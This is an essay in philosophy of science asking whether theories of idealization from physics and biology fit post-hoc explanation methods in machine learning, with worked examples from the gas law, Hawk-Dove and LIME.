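# Do theories of scientific idealization fit machine-learning explanation?

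## What idealization is, and how machine-learning models are explained

Scientists often use models they know to be false to explain phenomena. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). Physicists derive it by assuming that gas particles never interact. Real molecules do interact, but the law still explains why a balloon expands as it is carried up a mountain. Philosophers of science call a deliberate false assumption like this an idealization, and they have theories about when idealizations help and when they do harm.

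Machine-learning researchers, who build computer models by fitting them to examples, have a similar problem. Many of their models are too complicated for anyone to follow, so they explain them with simpler ones. These simpler models are also false, because they work differently from the originals and sometimes give different answers. If the gas law explains although it is false, can a simple, false account of a neural network explain as well? Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that it can. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, had already compared most explanation methods to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. They were less optimistic, because a person who does not know where such a model breaks down can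 easily be misled by it.

A deliberate falsehood does not by itself make a model good or bad. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. As a result, the model attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later had to remove the shortcut. The gas law also contains deliberate falsehoods, but it dates from 1834 and physicists still use it.

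### Idealization, abstraction and approximation

Philosophers call the thing a model represents its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes an idealized model as a deliberate simplification or distortion of a complicated target, made so that scientists can handle or understand that target. Two other ways of departing from the full truth are easy to confuse with idealization.

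Abstraction means leaving something out. An astronomer who models the planets by their positions over time, and ignores everything else about them, has given an incomplete description without saying anything false. If the astronomer also treats the planets as perfect spheres, that is an idealization, because planets are not perfect spheres. Sullivan's example is the map of the London Underground. The map omits a great deal, such as the depth of the tunnels, and so far it is an abstraction. But it also draws neat straight lines where the tunnels bend, and makes the Circle line look like a circle. A passenger who took those shapes literally would have false beliefs about where the tunnels run. (Some philosophers draw the line elsewhere, and count it as abstraction when a modeller neglects a factor that does have an effect, even though the description is then false.)

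Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, proposes that an approximation is an inexact description of the target system, while an idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties also describe the target inexactly. Saying that the pendulum on the wall swings with a period of roughly two seconds is approximating, while reasoning about it by imagining another pendulum, with a weightless string and all its mass at a single point, is idealizing. Similarly, "the pressure is about one atmosphere" is an approximation when said of a gas, and a gas of particles that never interact is an idealization.

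### Trained models and black boxes

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal if the sum is high enough. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the facts of the application, such as income and debts, and the last outputs a label, "approve" or "deny". A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on past cases and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong.

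The bank's engineers developed the network and can print out every weight, but they still cannot follow what it does or tell why it turned down a particular applicant. Fleisher separates this problem from two more familiar ones, in which a company keeps its code secret or an applicant lacks the technical knowledge to read it.

One reason networks are hard to understand is their size. Some had hundreds of billions of connections by the time Fleisher wrote. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that even a plain weighted sum becomes incomprehensible once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, although anyone can inspect each weight. The other reason is that a network's individual weights do not stand for things in the world, as the numbers for mass and velocity do in a simple physics model. Oh (2024) takes up this observation, made by Freiesleben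 and colleagues, in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Fleisher expects that even if researchers found out what each unit responds to, it would often be a strange, gerrymandered property that people have no words for.

A black-box model is a trained model that reaches its outputs in a way people cannot follow. Its code and weights may still be public.

### Four ways to explain one decision

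Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for making the outputs or workings of such models understandable. Most of these methods are "post hoc", meaning they leave the black-box model as it is and produce a separate account of it afterwards. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, suggest treating any explanation of a model's prediction as itself a model, and define this "explanation model" as an interpretable approximation of the original. Many of these explanation models are idealizations by Norton's definition, even if the field calls them approximations, because the researcher builds a second system and studies it to learn about the first.

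The usual measure of such an account is its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the explained model does. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely. Fleisher adds that some unfaithfulness is inherent in this kind of explanation. If a simple model reproduced the black box perfectly, the bank could use the simple model instead.

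The main families of methods answer different questions about the same decision. Suppose the bank's network has turned down an applicant with an income of £30,000.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to this one output. Suppose that the network puts out a score for approval, that the average score over all applicants is 60, and that this applicant scored 20. The attribution method SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, divides up the gap of 40 points: income might account for −30, debts for −15, and years in the current job for +5. In symbols,

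f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ,

where f(x) is the network's output for the applicant x, φ₀ is the average output, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one feature. How much a feature seems to contribute can depend on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages over every order in which one could reveal them. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, gets its numbers by fitting a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs on altered copies of the application. The weighted sum only has to match the network near this one applicant, which makes the explanation local, and it may be badly wrong about other people.

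An applicant who is denied credit probably wants to know what would have led to approval, which attributions leave out. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions* (2020) discusses a credit denial in which annual income and loan amount come out as important. The attribution weights alone don't show whether changing one would have been enough for approval, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would have failed.

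A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. In general, such an explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and that it would have returned p′ if the values had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on. Ideally, the second set of values is as close as possible to the first. The applicant learns how the decision depended on external facts but learns nothing about the network's internal state.

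Calling this an idealization is a little awkward. The statement about £45,000 can be exactly true of the network, and since it leaves out nearly everything else, it looks more like an abstraction. Sullivan still counts it as idealizing, because a method has to pick a few of a great many possible scenarios and present them as the relevant ones. If there is a falsehood, it is the suggestion that the chosen scenario is what mattered.

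A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box across all inputs. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defines it as a simpler model M such that M(x) ≈ f(x), where f is the original model. (The term surrogate model also covers local imitations, such as LIME's weighted sum.) For the bank, M might be a small decision tree whose first question is whether the applicant's income is below £35,000. If it is, the tree denies the loan. If not, the next question is whether debts exceed half the income. A loan officer could learn such a tree in a minute, but for some applicants it would give a different answer from the network. Adding questions would reduce the disagreements, but a tree with two hundred questions explains very little. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe this as a three-way trade-off between the approximation's simplicity, its accuracy,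 and the size of the domain it covers.

The remaining family, mechanistic interpretability, studies the network's internal parts. In the bank's network, a researcher might look for a circuit, a group of connected units, that computes something like the ratio of debt to income, and then trace how later layers use the result. Some people separate this work from the post hoc methods because it examines the model's internals. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, think the separation matters little for their purposes. A circuit-level account gives people more information than an attribution does, but the additional information is about the network.

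### The network and the world

The last remark depends on Sullivan's distinction between two questions. The model-model question is how an explanation relates to the machine-learning model it explains. For the bank, this is whether the network's output depended on income as much as the attribution indicates. The model-world question is how the model relates to the part of the world it was trained on. For the bank, this is whether the network has learned anything true about who repays loans.

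Good answers to one do not guarantee good answers to the other. A bank could have a perfectly faithful explanation of a network that is hopeless at predicting repayment. Oh and Jin write the whole arrangement as a chain,

f ← h\* ← g\*,

in which f is now the real phenomenon, h\* the trained model that approximates it, and g\* the explanation that approximates h\*. They call the model reliable when its predictions match what happens in the world, and the explanation faithful when it matches the model. They also object to the label "model-model", since it seems to put the explanation and the network on the same level, as if both were candidate pictures of the world. They prefer "model-of-model". The worry is reasonable as a warning to readers, though Sullivan's own argument does not trade on the confusion: she introduces the distinction precisely because an XAI method idealizes another model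 and not the world.

Idealization can come in at either link. Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine-learning models in science work as highly idealized toy models, which strongly distort their targets but still let scientists learn about them. If that is right, a scientist who explains such a model with LIME has an idealized explanation of an already idealized model.

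### Why the theories may not fit

Sullivan is hopeful about borrowing from the philosophy of science, but she also raises the main doubt about it. She writes that philosophers did not base their theories of idealization on anything like machine learning, and she names several differences. Machine-learning models are complex, unlike the simple scientific models that philosophers study. A physicist writes down equations that represent processes in the target, whereas people often turn to machine learning because they have no such equations or only want predictions. In XAI, the target is another model. Páez makes the same observation about global surrogates, and concludes that current theories of understanding do not easily accommodate them. Finally, scientists usually idealize to move from particular cases to something general, while a method like LIME distorts a network's general behaviour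 to focus on one case. Sullivan still applies an existing theory as a working hypothesis, but allows that the mature theories may turn out to be "altogether ill-suited" to XAI.

Some of these differences matter more than others. The claim that physics has theories and machine learning lacks them is probably too strong. Oh cites an argument by Andrews that theory shapes data from the start, through the choice of what to investigate and how to measure it. Somebody at the bank decided to record income, and somebody decided what counts as a default. But these choices don't give each individual weight a meaning, so they only partly restore the similarity to physics. The complexity of machine-learning models bears mainly on the model-world question, because the explanation models are simple, often simpler than those in physics textbooks.

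The lack of a background theory of the target seems harder to get around. When physicists set the interactions between molecules to zero, they can use a theory of gases to work out how large the interactions are and at what pressures they start to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues had no comparable theory when they chose a weighted sum for LIME. They note that if a network is highly non-linear even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful explanation of that form, and they propose to estimate afterwards, from samples, how well the explanation fits the network. But a network is in some respects a far more convenient target than a gas, because anyone with access can run it on any input as often as they like. So some parts of a theory of idealization may well fit machine-learning explanation better than others.

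Sullivan splits an idealization into its purpose, the scientific practice that it belongs to, the ideals behind that practice, the rules that turn those ideals into tests, and the explanation that users finally see. For a comparison with physics and biology, a slightly different division is more convenient:

1. The test of relevance. A modeller needs some way to tell which factors made a difference to the outcome and which ones it is safe to distort. In a gas at low pressure and high temperature, interactions between molecules hardly affect the relation between pressure and volume. It is much less obvious what the equivalent would be for the features of a loan application.

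2. The range of validity. The gas law fails at high pressure, and physicists know this. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask for the same from explanations of AI: the recipient has to know where the approximation is reliable, where it breaks down, and where nobody can tell.

3. The way of checking. One traditional check is de-idealization, in which scientists replace the false assumption with a more accurate one and see whether the result survives. Philosophers disagree about whether an idealization needs this. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the standard account of the check has itself become too idealized.

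4. The target. The theories assume that a model is about some part of the world. An explanation of the bank's network is about the network, unless somebody uses it to draw conclusions about borrowers.

5. The purpose and the audience. Philosophers of science usually take it for granted that the purpose is understanding and that the audience consists of scientists who know where the distortions lie. A rejected loan applicant may have no interest in how the network works, and may only want recourse, which is the field's word for advice on what to change in order to get a different decision.

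## How the theories built for physics and biology justify a false assumption

### What pressure does to the gas law

Scientists first arrived at the ideal gas law by measuring gases, and only later derived it from assumptions about molecules. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, go through the modern derivation, which is short enough to show where the false assumption comes in. It begins with a quantity called the partition function,

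Z = Σ e^(−E/kT),

which is a sum over every state the gas could be in. Each state gets a weight that depends on its energy E and the temperature T (k is a constant of nature). Now assume that the N molecules in the container never interact. Each of them can then be anywhere in the volume V, wherever the others happen to be, so the number of states open to it is proportional to V. For all N molecules together, the sum is proportional to V multiplied by itself N times, or Vᴺ. The pressure depends on how fast the logarithm of Z changes with volume:

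P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V.

This is the ideal gas law, because Nk is the same number as nR.

If the molecules do interact, the position of each one affects all the others, and the tidy factor Vᴺ gives way to a sum over all the positions of all the molecules. Physicists can still approach the answer step by step, with a formula called the virial expansion, which Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set against the gas law. For one mole of gas,

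PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for interactions among triplets, and so on. Deleting everything after the 1 leaves the gas law.

For carbon dioxide near 300 K, measured values of B are around −120 cubic centimetres per mole. It is negative because the molecules mostly attract each other, which lowers the pressure. According to the gas law, a mole of carbon dioxide at this temperature exerts a pressure of 1 bar when it fills about 24,900 cubic centimetres. The first correction is

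B/V = −120 / 24,900 ≈ −0.005,

so the law is off by about half a percent. Now squeeze the same mole into 499 cubic centimetres, where the law predicts 50 bar. The first correction becomes

B/V = −120 / 499 ≈ −0.24,

and brings the pressure down to about 38 bar.

B is the same in both calculations, so the assumption that molecules don't interact is just as false at 1 bar as at 50. Carbon dioxide molecules that meet attract each other just as strongly at either pressure, but in the larger container they are rarely close enough for the attraction to matter. Heating the gas also reduces the error, since B is only about half as large at 400 K. Whether half a percent is small enough depends on the job. It makes no difference to an explanation of why balloons expand, but someone calibrating a precise pressure gauge would have to correct for it.

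### Distortions that scientists mean to remove

Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he reduced resistance as far as he could and assumed that the result would be about the same with none. The philosopher Ernan McMullin called this Galilean idealization. On his account, as Rohwer and Rice (2013) summarize it in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, scientists may assume almost anything false if it makes an intractable problem tractable. But they must be able to correct the assumption later, at least in principle, using theory rather than guesswork. The virial expansion meets this condition very well, since each term restores some of what the ideal gas law leaves out. If theory couldn't be used to work out how to correct a model, or if a supposedly minor correction changed the result completely, there would be little reason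 to think the model had ever been close to the truth.

A Galilean idealization also loses its justification once computers or mathematical methods can solve the full problem. The 5-kilometre limit in the Dutch nitrogen model was a shortcut of this kind, and the modellers removed it. But physicists have had the virial expansion for more than a century and still explain balloons with the ideal gas law, so they must have some other reason for keeping the law.

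Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, allowed for other reasons to idealize. He noted that philosophers agreed that idealization was important but showed little sign of converging on an account of it. He proposed studying idealization as a practice and asking what modellers do, what they ultimately want from the model (which he calls their representational ideal), and what justifies their approach.

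In Galilean idealization, modellers introduce distortions for practical reasons and later remove them, because they ultimately want a complete and accurate description. In minimalist idealization, they include only the core causal factors, the ones that make a difference to whether the phenomenon occurs and to its essential character, and they want accuracy only about those factors. Isolating these factors is justified because it helps explain the phenomenon, so more computing power would not be a reason to put the others back.

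Multiple-models idealization means building several models that contradict one another, without expecting a single best one to emerge. The justification is that modellers want qualities that trade off against each other, such as precision and generality, so a more precise model is usually less general. Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which found that its forecasts were most accurate when it used three inconsistent models. Presumably the Service would drop the practice if one model started to forecast better than the three together.

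The same false assumption can be a different type of idealization depending on who makes it and why. A student who ignores molecular interactions because the calculation is too hard is making a Galilean idealization, while a physicist who can do the calculation but ignores the interactions to show that they don't matter is making a minimalist one. In *Idealization*, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) concluded that idealization is not a unified concept, because each of the three types has its own justification.

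### Removing everything that made no difference

Michael Strevens has the most developed minimalist account. In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), he argues that to understand why something happened is to grasp a correct explanation of it. His earlier book *Depth* sets out a procedure for finding one.

To find which factors made a difference to an event, we start with a list of true statements about its causes that logically entail that the event occurred. The derivation has to mirror the causal process, so a barometer reading, for example, can't explain a storm. We then remove one statement. If the event still follows from the rest, the factor in that statement made no difference. We repeat this until we can't remove any more statements without breaking the derivation. The factors in the remaining statements are the difference-makers.

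Suppose a child threw a red stone weighing 412 grams at a window, at 15 metres per second, and the window broke. An explanation can leave out the stone's colour, because the other facts still imply that the window broke, but it has to include the throw. It also has to include the stone's mass, though not the exact figure, because any stone heavier than, say, 200 grams would have broken the glass at that speed. The resulting explanation is less specific than the original description, and every statement in it is true.

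A merely abstract explanation of Boyle's law (at constant temperature, a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume) would leave out collisions between molecules. The textbook explanation idealizes by assuming that the molecules never collide. On Strevens's account, an idealized model has to get the difference-makers right. The rest of its content is false if taken literally, but its role is to point to factors that made no difference. Setting the collisions to zero makes it conspicuous that they don't matter here.

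On this account, a scientist may distort anything that is not a difference-maker and nothing that is. To find out whether an idealization has gone wrong, one replaces the false value with the true one and sees whether the outcome changes. For a mole of carbon dioxide in 499 cubic centimetres, it changes from 50 bar to about 38, so the interactions were making a difference and nobody had any business setting them to zero. The answer depends on how exactly one states the outcome, however. If the question is only why the pressure rises when somebody pushes in the piston, the interactions may be irrelevant even at that density. A test of relevance needs a precise statement of what it is that the factors are relevant to. (Sullivan later adapts this test to software.)

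Strict entailment is a demanding standard, and some philosophers prefer one that allows for degrees. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealization harmless if correcting it "wouldn't make much difference in the predicted value" (quoted in Rice 2019, *Models Don't Decompose That Way*). By that standard, the gas law is harmless for carbon dioxide at 1 bar, even for someone who wants a numerical value for the pressure.

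### Falsehoods that bring out a pattern

Catherine Elgin calls useful idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". On her view, a model can exemplify features that it shares with its target, much as a paint card in a shop exemplifies a colour. The card is small and made of paper, and the wall is neither, but a customer who knows how paint cards work looks only at the colour. An imaginary gas of molecules that never attract each other exemplifies the relation between pressure, volume and temperature in the same way. Real gases have nearly the same relation, but it is harder to see in them. The card fails if the paint in the tin is a different colour, or if the customer doesn't know which of the card's features to look at.

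Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* (2026) starts from the complexity of the world. Many factors influence any phenomenon, and the people who want it explained care about only some of them. For example, mountain bluebirds in North America settle in burned areas, and more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. One biologist may ask how access to resources draws the western birds in, another why some of them stay put, and a third where their aggression comes from. For Potochnik, these biologists are asking about different causal patterns in the same events, where a causal pattern is a regular way in which the outcome depends on certain factors. She argues that scientists have to distort some patterns to show another clearly.

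This allows more than Strevens does, because a biologist may distort a factor that makes a real difference to the outcome if it is incidental to the question. But in earlier work that Rice discusses, Potochnik requires an explanation to take account of every factor that significantly influences the probability of the event. An idealization therefore goes wrong if it hides a significant influence, or if the phenomenon doesn't follow the pattern.

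Potochnik also thinks that false assumptions carry information. When biologists explain cooperation with game theory, they leave out genes and assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. No species reproduces exactly that way, but a biologist who applies the assumption to a particular species conveys that its actual system of inheritance doesn't stop it from following the pattern the model describes. Adding the genetics would make the explanation fit that species better, but the explanation would no longer show what bacteria and governments have in common.

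### Hawks, doves and infinite populations

Animals of the same species often fight over food or mates without seriously injuring each other. In the early 1970s, biologists commonly explained this restraint by group selection, the idea that it evolved because it was good for the species. John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in 1973 that selection acting on individuals could produce it too. Rohwer and Rice go through a simple version of their model, the Hawk-Dove game.

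Two animals compete for a resource that would raise the winner's reproductive success by V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its reproductive success by C, which is more than V. A dove displays but retreats if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or getting hurt, so each receives (V − C)/2 on average, which is negative. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves share the resource and get V/2 each.

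In a population of doves, a single hawk does very well. In a population of hawks, a single dove does better than the rest, because nothing is better than a loss. In between there is a mixture at which both strategies do equally well. If x is the proportion of hawks, this happens when

x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V = (1 − x)V/2,

which simplifies to x = V/C. With V = 2 and C = 10, one animal in five is a hawk. Both strategies then earn 0.8 on average, and most contests end without a fight.

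Rohwer and Rice count seven idealizations in the model. The population is infinite, opponents meet at random, and the animals reproduce asexually. Contests always involve two animals, both have the same options and payoffs, and the payoffs never change. The winner gains offspring in exact proportion to the resource it wins.

The assumptions in Maynard Smith and Price's model don't fit comfortably under any of Weisberg's three kinds of idealization. One model is enough, so this is not multiple-models idealization. It is not Galilean either, because the assumptions make the result apply to many species, and better computers would give no reason to remove them. Maynard Smith and Price also didn't claim to have isolated the causes at work in any particular population, as minimalist idealization would require. Rohwer and Rice propose a fourth kind, hypothetical pattern idealization, for models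 that show how something could have come about. They consider such a model explanatory, since it helps to answer a why-question, but deny that it is an explanation of any actual case.

It is less clear how to tell when an idealization of this kind has gone wrong. A mistake in the algebra would refute the claim that individual selection could lead to restraint, and so, probably, would a proof that the result vanishes in every finite population, but observing one unusually violent species would not. The account otherwise gives a modeller a lot of freedom, which seems acceptable as long as nobody claims that restraint actually evolved this way in a particular species, such as red deer.

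### When the false parts do not come out

McMullin, Strevens, and Elgin and Sober all hold that a good idealized model has an accurate part that explains and a false part that doesn't undermine the explanation. Rice thinks this is often wrong. The view requires that we can separate what matters in the target from what doesn't, and what is accurate in the model from what isn't, and that the accurate parts correspond to what matters. Rice leaves the first requirement to metaphysics and disputes the other two.

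Rice uses the ideal gas law as an example. To derive how fast the molecules move, physicists assume that their velocities are statistically independent. They need this assumption to apply the central limit theorem (roughly, that the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve). Rice thinks there is no answer to what the law would look like without its idealizations, or to which of its parts are accurate, because an ideal gas is a different kind of system from any real gas and misrepresents real gases throughout.

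The virial expansion makes the ideal gas law a difficult example for Rice. Physicists can put the interactions between molecules back, and the gas law becomes the first term of a more accurate formula, with further terms whose size they can calculate. That is fairly close to the separation that Rice says is impossible. He could correctly reply that the first term doesn't describe anything inside a real gas, but Strevens needs only how pressure depends on volume and temperature.

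Rice's biological example is stronger. The Hardy-Weinberg model says that if two variants of a gene have frequencies p and q and nothing disturbs them, then in every later generation a proportion p² of the animals have two copies of the first variant, 2pq have one of each, and q² have two copies of the second. Among other things, the model assumes an infinite population. This rules out genetic drift, the random change in frequencies that occurs because some animals happen to leave more offspring than others. Rice points out that drift makes a difference in every real population.

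How much difference this makes depends on the size of the population. In one generation, drift typically changes the frequency by about √(pq/2N), where N is the number of animals. If p and q are both 0.5, that is 0.05 for 50 animals and about 0.0016 for 50,000. Over a single generation in a large population, the assumption is as safe as the gas law at 1 bar. But drift accumulates, and any finite population will eventually lose one of the variants unless mutation or migration brings it back. An infinite population never does. For a question about the very long run, the assumption therefore misrepresents what decides the outcome, however large the population is.

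Rice's other example is the phase transition, such as the boiling of a liquid. Physicists represent it as a sharp break in certain mathematical functions, and in statistical mechanics those functions have a sharp break only if the number of particles is infinite. A real liquid has a finite number of particles, but if physicists assumed a finite number, the functions would have no sharp break and this explanation of boiling would fail.

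If models like these explain, it can't be because they get the difference-makers right. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some models explain because there is an account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale, whatever the details. Physicists call this shared behavior universality. Fluids and magnets are very different materials, but near certain critical temperatures they follow the same laws. To explain why, physicists use renormalization. They replace the description of a material with a slightly coarser one and repeat the process. Many of the small-scale details drop out, and the descriptions of fluids and magnets end up the same. A very simple model, such as particles hopping on a grid, can belong to the same class as real fluids, so physicists can use it to study them.

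On this view, a modeller may distort anything, including difference-makers, as long as the model and the target belong to the same class with respect to the behaviour in question. Physicists can tell which systems belong to a class when they have carried out the renormalization, but Rice doesn't require this. He thinks that scientists may rely on universality as an empirical fact, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out the exact boundaries of many of these classes. In those cases, the main evidence that the model and its target share a class is that they have behaved alike so far, which is weak evidence when conditions change. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, agrees with Rice that restricting explanation to harmless or correctable idealizations is untenable.

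### Does the falsehood itself add to understanding?

Philosophers broadly agree that idealizations are useful and that an explanation has to be accurate in some respect. They disagree about whether a false assumption can itself be part of what someone understands. Those who think explanation or understanding requires truth, or something close to it, are called factivists or veritists.

Strevens holds that the false part of a model conveys the truth that certain factors made no difference. Kareem Khalifa thinks that understanding requires belief in an approximately true explanation, and that the idealization is scaffolding that helps people reach that understanding. Insa Lawler says that idealizations enable understanding without being part of its content. Christopher Pincock defends veritism, which he defines as the claim that truth is a necessary condition on explanation. Elgin and Potochnik,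 by contrast, think that some of the falsehoods belong to the understanding itself.

Sullivan, who later wrote *SIDEs*, and Khalifa make the most detailed case against these theories. They argue that ignoring molecular interactions in the ideal gas law is only a convenience, which makes the calculation easier and the interactions' irrelevance easier to notice. The virial expansion leads to the same conclusion without the false assumption, because the extra terms for interactions are vanishingly small at low density. They add that the conclusion is valuable only because this accurate calculation confirms it. If the interactions had mattered in the accurate calculation, the ideal gas law would have wrongly implied that they were irrelevant.

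Sullivan and Khalifa argue that an idealization isn't valuable merely because it helped people notice an irrelevance they might otherwise have missed. In their deliberately absurd example, people can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished Einstein. The pretence would lead them to a truth, but nobody would want to call it a valuable contribution to physics. Sullivan and Khalifa also distinguish understanding a phenomenon from finding a model legible, or easy to follow, as crackpot theories often are.

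In an earlier paper, Doyle, Khalifa and colleagues argued for the opposite conclusion. They held that a falsehood provides understanding if no more accurate replacement would provide better understanding, and that the gas law's assumption passes this test. They counted easy calculation and the highlighting of irrelevant factors among the marks of understanding. In the later paper, Khalifa rejects the assumption that these have epistemic value, meaning value for knowing and understanding rather than just convenience. So the two papers agree about the physics and disagree mainly about whether a person's ability to take something in is part of understanding it.

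One of the earlier paper's examples is harder to dismiss as convenience. Helium turns into a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.17 K. If one treats liquid helium as a gas of particles that never interact, which is not even approximately true, quantum theory predicts such a transition at 3.3 K. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the transition does occur, and Doyle and colleagues say that a more accurate description does not entail it. If they are right, Sullivan and Khalifa's second step fails in this case. Sullivan and Khalifa would probably reply that experiments support the prediction, as they say of idealized models in economics, but that is a different kind of support from an accurate derivation.

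Potochnik tries to shift the burden of proof. She argues that veritism leaves three features of science unexplained, not that it is impossible to maintain. Scientists keep idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available. They give several explanations of the same phenomenon and seldom merge them. Their explanations also reflect the particular researchers' interests, although those interests can't affect what is true.

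None of this seems decisive. Sullivan and Khalifa can account for the first feature, since they allow that scientists may keep an idealization permanently because it is convenient. The third feature concerns which truths to look for, which a requirement that explanations be true doesn't settle, so a veritist can leave that choice to the bluebird researchers. The second is more of a problem, because if truth were the only aim, we would expect biologists to be working towards a single integrated account, and mostly they aren't. But a veritist could say that they are collecting several partial truths.

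A veritist could also say that an idealization is true of the pattern, even if it is false of the gas. Potochnik agrees that it is true of the pattern. But the thing to be explained was the behaviour of a real gas, and the particles in real gases interact. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, takes a position in between, arguing that models can be inaccurate throughout and still give scientists factive understanding.

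Sullivan and Khalifa require an idealized explanation to be backed by a more accurate inference or good data, whether or not the audience ever sees it. Potochnik instead requires the explanation to address the pattern that puzzled the particular person asking.

### What the accounts take for granted

Most of these accounts assume that a model has a target in the world. The Hawk-Dove game has none, so Rohwer and Rice had to add a category for it.

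Strevens uses entailment to distinguish the factors that matter from those that don't, Potochnik considers how strongly a factor influences the outcome, and Batterman and Rice use the mathematics of universality. In the examples from physics, scientists make this distinction mostly by using an established theory, which also shows how far they can trust the idealization. Rice's unexplained universality classes are the main case in which scientists idealize without knowing those limits.

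Justifying a false assumption also requires a more realistic description to check it against. The virial expansion provides this check for the ideal gas law, and a calculation with a finite population provides it for a model that assumes an infinite one. Luo and Chua have recently argued for looser checks that stop short of fully reversing the idealization, but these also require a more realistic description.

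In these theories, the aim of idealization is nearly always understanding. Even the National Weather Service, which wants predictions, is trying to learn about the world. The debate over whether falsehoods have epistemic value would hardly make sense if the model were meant to help somebody decide what to do next.

Potochnik gives an explanation's audience a larger role than anyone else does, but the audience she has in mind is mostly researchers, who choose their own idealizations or learn them in training, along with their exceptions.

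## The argument that explanation methods are idealized models

Fleisher claims that explainable AI idealizes in the same way as physics and biology. The claim is mostly about LIME, which fits a weighted sum to a black-box model's outputs for inputs near one case. To judge it, we need to know which falsehoods LIME introduces and at which step.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any model, so LIME uses nothing about the model except its outputs. Suppose a classifier has decided that a message comes from a discussion group about atheism and not from one about Christianity, and somebody wants to know why. LIME goes through five steps:

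1. It describes the message in terms that a person can follow, as a list of words, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. The classifier itself may work with something much less readable. For a photograph, the list consists of patches of similar pixels.

2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, or by graying out patches.

3. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the outputs.

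4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. A copy z at distance D from the original x gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). This is 1 for the original and falls towards 0 as more words go missing. The user or the software has to set σ, which determines how wide the neighbourhood is.

5. It fits a weighted sum that contains at most K words. A statistical procedure called the lasso picks the K words, and ordinary least squares then finds their weights. Every other word gets a weight of zero.

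In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f(z) is the black box's output on a copy z, and g(z′) is the weighted sum's output on z′, the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros. L is small when the two outputs agree, and disagreements on the copies closest to the original count the most. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any explanation with more than K words, which rules out longer explanations however accurate they are.

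An invented example shows the effect of this limit. Suppose that only two words in the message affect the classifier, "Posting" and "Host". The classifier puts the probability of atheism at 0.90 when both are present, 0.80 without "Host", 0.40 without "Posting" and 0.30 without either. If K is 2, LIME reproduces these probabilities exactly, with a constant of 0.30, a weight of 0.50 for "Posting" and a weight of 0.10 for "Host". If K is 1, LIME keeps "Posting" at 0.50 and sets "Host" to zero. The weighted sum is still within 0.10 of the classifier's probability for all four versions of the message, but it falsely represents "Host" as contributing nothing.

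The two words come from a real classifier, which correctly classified about 94% of the messages that Ribeiro and colleagues had held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages came from the atheism group.

Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow.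 Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions. After seeing the explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The researchers planted the flaw themselves, so they knew beforehand what a correct explanation would look like, though people often retell this as the discovery of a hidden flaw. Knowing the correct explanation makes this a better test of LIME, but a bank or a hospital doesn't have that knowledge.

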